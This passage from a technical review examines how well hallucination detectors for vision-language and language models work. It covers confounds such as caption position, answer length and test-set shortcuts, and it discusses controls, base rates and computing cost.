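| Detector | Average AUROC, six models | Share of score drop due to position | Performance with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the word | 0.703 | Score doesn't drop | Chance or below |
| Entropy over the next word | 0.719 | Score doesn't drop | Chance or below |
| Whether image patches predict the word | 0.762 | None | Chance or below |
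| Similarity of the word to image patches | 0.732 | 20% | Just above chance |
| Similarity to patches and to the prompt | 0.795 | 67% | Just above chance |
| Attention to the image | 0.813 | 93% | Little changed |
| Attention to the caption so far | 0.812 | 98% | Little changed |
| Position alone | 0.797 | | |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | | |

An object's position in the caption, used alone, came within 0.016 of the best detector. In both LLaVA models, position divided by caption length beat all seven detectors. Position probably works because models describe large, obvious objects first and small, doubtful ones later. It did less well on a second set of photographs, Objects365, where it averaged 0.660 and the best detector averaged 0.714.

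To see which detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption onwards and deleted all the sentences before them. This moved each object earlier but also removed the content of the deleted sentences, so in a second version they replaced those sentences with filler of about the same length, such as a remark about balanced composition. When the detector was attention to the image, the replacement lowered the hallucination score by only about 7% as much as the deletion did, so position accounted for about 93% of the fall. This may be because a token's attention weights add up to 1, so a longer caption leaves less attention for the image. This dependence on position was weaker in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4 than in the older models.

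For the last column, the researchers replaced the photograph with a plain grey image but kept the caption and its labels. A detector that uses the image should then fail to separate real objects from invented ones. The two attention detectors still separated them nearly as well as with the photograph in three of the six models, though in Qwen3-VL both got worse.

The shortcut fails when the order of the caption changes. Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as a blind user might want, and hallucinations then came earlier. To make the comparison fair, they scored only objects that appeared in both the usual and reordered captions. The attention detectors' performance fell to nearly chance for LLaVA-1.5-13B and dropped less for the three newer models.

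They also used the grey image to divide the hallucinated objects into two groups. If the model still predicted the object without the photograph, they called the hallucination language-based, such as a spoon supplied by the language prior. They called the rest image-sensitive, which should include spoons misread from a reflection. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, detectors that use the model's internals beat those that use output probabilities by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC on the language-based group, but had no consistent advantage on the image-sensitive group. This fits the idea that hallucinated objects have at least two sources, and it suggests that one detector will seldom catch both. The image-sensitive group is less clean, because a model may also drop a word just because a grey image is unusual. The split also leaves out real objects, so it can't show how many of them the model would still predict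 from the grey image.

A masking score could have the same weakness as the attention detectors. Late in a long caption, the preceding text makes many words likely, so covering part of the photograph may change a late word less than an early one even when the object is real. The score would then flag late words, and on COCO it would often be right. Chen and colleagues left out methods that need more than one pass, so their results don't show how much this matters.

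### A trend that reverses

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2026) found that accounting for an object's position in the caption can reverse the apparent relationship between attention and hallucination. Earlier work had reported that models attend more to the image when they name a real object. This was true of LLaVA-1.5-7B on average, but at most caption positions the model attended to the image at least as much when it named a hallucinated object.

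Suppose real objects get 30% of a model's attention early in the caption and 10% late, while hallucinated objects get 32% and 12%. The hallucinated objects get more attention in both places. But if 80% of the real objects and only 30% of the hallucinated ones come early, real objects average 26% and hallucinated ones 18%. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

Repetition also complicates the comparison. Models mention real objects more often than hallucinated ones, and they attend less to the image when repeating a mention than when making the first one. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, most of the gap in attention between real and hallucinated objects disappeared. Average attention to the image is therefore a weak indicator of whether an object is present, though individual attention heads may still carry useful information.

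Their own detector, HaloProbe, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. One network estimates the probability g that an object is real from its position and repetition alone. A second network reads attention and confidence, and trains on data in which real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and repetition count, so it can't use those features as a shortcut. If its estimate is f, the combined probability is

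p = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

With f = 0.7, an early object with g = 0.95 gets a probability of 0.98, and a late one with g = 0.4 gets 0.61.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90%. The accuracy is misleading because calling every object real would be right more than 84% of the time. The same strategy would score about 0.91 on F1, compared with HaloProbe's published 0.941, because that F1 counts real objects as the positive class. Based on the published precision and recall, HaloProbe caught about 60% of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones.

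HaloProbe's performance depended more on position and repetition than on detailed attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues used it to remove hallucinations from captions, an average of 19.4% of captions still contained one. This rose to 36.1% without position and repetition, but only to 22.0% without detailed attention.

### Test sets that give away the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for shortcuts in the test sets. They ran 22 detection methods on six of these sets. In four of the six, the model reads a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt instead of writing its own, and the detector reads the model's activations as it processes them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that measures how similar the wording of the two answers is, without using the model. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four. Their own probe, which reads how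 activations change between upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

One of the 22 methods, a perturbation test, corrupts an answer by swapping a name, changing a number, adding or removing a negation, or overstepping a stated limit. A probe then learns from the difference between the activations for the original and corrupted answers, without hallucination labels. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.571, but the test set had only about 100 RAGTruth answers, so chance alone could produce a score that far from 0.5. The paper reports that no method was significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, yet states in its conclusion that this one was. The method's AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.710 in an appendix but 0.54 in the main results. Neither figure is strong evidence for learning from corrupted answers.

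A second method, closer to resampling, draws ten answers and gives a probe the variance of the activations across them. The table lists scores of 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench, another set of freely written answers, but 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low score to the errors on TruthfulQA, which are myths the model states confidently and with little variation. If so, a tester would have to know the type of error before reading the score. But a probe trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers should have learned to treat low variance as a sign of error, so the explanation doesn't quite fit the method as described. The 0.78 also contradicts the paper's claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

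That claim is too broad in another way, because Bouke's gap method and LUMINA both did much better than that on RAGTruth. The tests used different samples and scored different units of text, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that removing the evidence detects unsupported text better than reading activations from a single run does.

The two best probes in *PARALLAX* scored 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across 12 models. Wording may account for some of this performance too, because the text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench. However, the paper says elsewhere that this baseline performed at chance on HaluBench.

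### The length of the answer

Answer length is a simple baseline for detecting errors in short factual answers, as position is for captions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares semantic entropy with several measures of answer length, using ten samples per question from two models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three sets of questions. A language model judged which answers were right.

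| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Spread of lengths across samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of the answer itself | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Semantic entropy did best, but with Mistral it beat average length by only 0.019. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps partly because the study counts refusals as hallucinations and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. The second row is itself a crude fragility score, since it measures how much the samples differ, so Llama's 0.751 isn't evidence against resampling. The other two rows are the real alternatives to fragility scores, because a long answer isn't necessarily fragile.

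The choice of labels also affected the results. When the researchers replaced labels based on word overlap with the judge's labels, the detection performance of semantic entropy for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.836 to 0.729, and that of a score based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584.

### Controls for a fragility score

A fragility claim needs a matched control that perturbs something irrelevant. If masking the cup lowers the probability of "cup" by 55 points and masking an equal area of bare table lowers it by 40, most of the drop comes from having any mask. Existing controls of this kind include Yang and colleagues' sham masks, Tong and colleagues' random words, and the filler sentences in the Princeton study. The detector should use the difference between the two effects for each statement, because some statements may be sensitive to any disturbance.

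The right and wrong answers should also have the same probability before perturbation, or the fragility score may only reflect differences in probability. A tester could pair each wrong answer with a right one of nearly equal probability and compute the AUROC within pairs. This test is demanding because models can be confident in wrong answers. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), models gave wrong answers more confidently and more consistently when the names in the question and answer often occurred together. Where that association was strongest, most detectors were barely better than chance.

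The fragility score also has to add something to a simple baseline. That baseline should use position and repetition for captions, length for short answers, and the answer's own probability for both. A higher AUROC for the fragility score isn't enough, because comparing AUROCs doesn't show whether the two scores contain the same information. A tester should train one classifier on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the fragility score, then compare them on new answers. Chen and colleagues did this with their seven detectors. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two attention detectors added nothing useful to position, but adding the other five raised AUPRC from 0.53 to 0.71. A perturbation score might add something too, even if it is weak by itself.

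The last control is to test the detector on new data, with every threshold and setting fixed in advance. *PARALLAX*'s own probe scored 0.522 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench, and 0.307 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth, which is worse than guessing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) cites a similar failure, in which an earlier truth probe, one of the two best in *PARALLAX*, fell to chance when the test sentences were negated.

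Transfer can work between similar tasks. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on one set of exam or trivia questions and tested it on others, and most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, the probe predicted its errors on TriviaQA from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.873, against 0.785 for semantic entropy. At that stage there is no answer to be grounded or ungrounded, so the probe must be estimating how likely the model is to get the question right. This makes it another useful baseline, because a fragility score that does no better may only be identifying hard questions.

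### How many warnings are right

The usefulness of a warning depends on how common confabulation is, even though AUROC doesn't. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, 5% of them confabulated, and a detector flags 70% of the confabulated statements and 30% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated (50) | 35 | 15 |
| Grounded (950) | 285 | 665 |

Of the 320 flags, 35 are right, or about 11%. The detector's AUROC is similar to that of many in the studies above, at about 0.77 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. On a test set with equal numbers of confabulated and grounded statements, 70% of its flags would be right. When only 5% of statements are confabulated, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 30% to under 4%, while still catching 70% of the confabulations, for half its flags to be right.

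The flags could still be useful if acting on them takes few resources. Among the 680 unflagged statements, 15 are confabulated, a rate of 2.2%, compared with 5% for all statements. A system could send the 320 flagged statements to a search engine or a stronger model, as Bhatnagar and colleagues propose for risky questions. Deleting them instead would remove 285 good statements along with 35 confabulated ones.

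If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 22% of the statements that both flagged would be confabulated. The real share would probably be lower, because two perturbation tests will often raise the same false alarms, for example on facts that the model learned from a single document.

### Cost and access

Perturbation tests also cost more than probes, and many of them need access that commercial systems don't provide.

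| Method | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | About ten more answers | Text only |
| Rewording the question | Up to ten rewordings, with an answer and a comparison for each | Text only |
| Noise in activations | Several more answers | Weights |
| Noise and gradients (EPGS) | Two gradient calculations | Weights |
| Two-stage deletion | Two rounds, with a run for every two-word span | Weights and labelled answers |
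| Removing a document | Two scoring runs | Token probabilities, from any model |
| Masking part of an image | One more run per object | Attention weights and labelled captions |
| Probe on a single run | Almost none | Activations and labelled answers |

For a 40-word question, two-stage deletion processes about 39 altered prompts, each with two candidate answers. These runs only score existing text, which is much quicker than writing new answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT's ten extra samples take about ten minutes of computing per question with a 70-billion-parameter model. The best probe in their timings took about a tenth of a second once the activations were available. Bhatnagar and colleagues estimate that their probe uses less than 0.1% of the computation for one token.

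Resampling works with closed models, but it locates errors imprecisely. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) notes that SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so it can't pick out a false phrase within one. The paper's own method uses the activations of a second model to find such phrases, so in principle the model that wrote the text could be closed.

A detector can also use a larger model only during training. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger model, the expert, to train a detector for a small model, the student. For each common token, the method finds the direction in the student's activations that best separates cases where the expert chose the same token from cases where it didn't. It then scores each new token by how typical it looks of cases where the two models agree. It combines these scores with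 ordinary measures of confidence into 15 numbers per answer, and a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the answer is correct. After training, the method needs only one run of the student and no perturbation.

On medical questions, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was between 0.66 and 0.84 for four students. When Ermilova and colleagues trained it on one batch of mathematics problems and tested it on the next, its balanced accuracy was close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.50 with two ways of labelling the answers. They attribute this to the batches differing in how many answers were right.

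The score also measures agreement with the expert's wording, which is only loosely related to grounding. The paper counts a student's token as correct if the expert has the same token in the same position, so a good answer that begins differently could count as mostly wrong. A confabulation that the expert would also have produced would look trustworthy.

### Small models and short answers

Most of the detection results above come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. These include all eight vision-language models in the Princeton study (six main ones and two newer versions), both models in *The Illusion of Progress*, every student model that Ermilova and colleagues tested, and the models in the main experiments on EPGS and two-stage deletion. *PARALLAX* included six larger models among its 12, but ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. Experiments with larger commercial models,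 such as the missing-image and "Are you sure?" tests, mostly measured how often the models changed or invented answers, and didn't measure how well a fragility score could separate right answers from wrong ones.

Increasing model size could help some detectors and hurt others. In *PARALLAX*, the probe over several layers improved on TruthfulQA from 0.590 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma to 0.808 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, but showed no such trend on HaluBench. SelfCheckGPT was close to chance on TruthfulQA at every size. The growing share of self-consistent errors should hurt resampling in particular. Reasoning before answering may also make detection harder. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it changes the internal states many detectors rely on.

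A single user can see the base-rate problem in one long answer. If a report has 200 statements and 5% of them are confabulated, the detector in the example would flag about 64 statements, and 7 of those would be confabulated. Better detectors may be hard to find, since none of the 16 methods that Kang and colleagues compared did well on long biographies.

Agents, which take actions as well as write text, are even harder to test by perturbation. Repeating a run may mean sending an email or changing a file again, so the tester needs a copy of the environment. Two runs may also retrieve different documents. To keep the evidence the same, the tester must record every search result and file from the first run and supply them in the second. This stops working once the agent requests something it didn't request in the first run, because the recording has no result to return.
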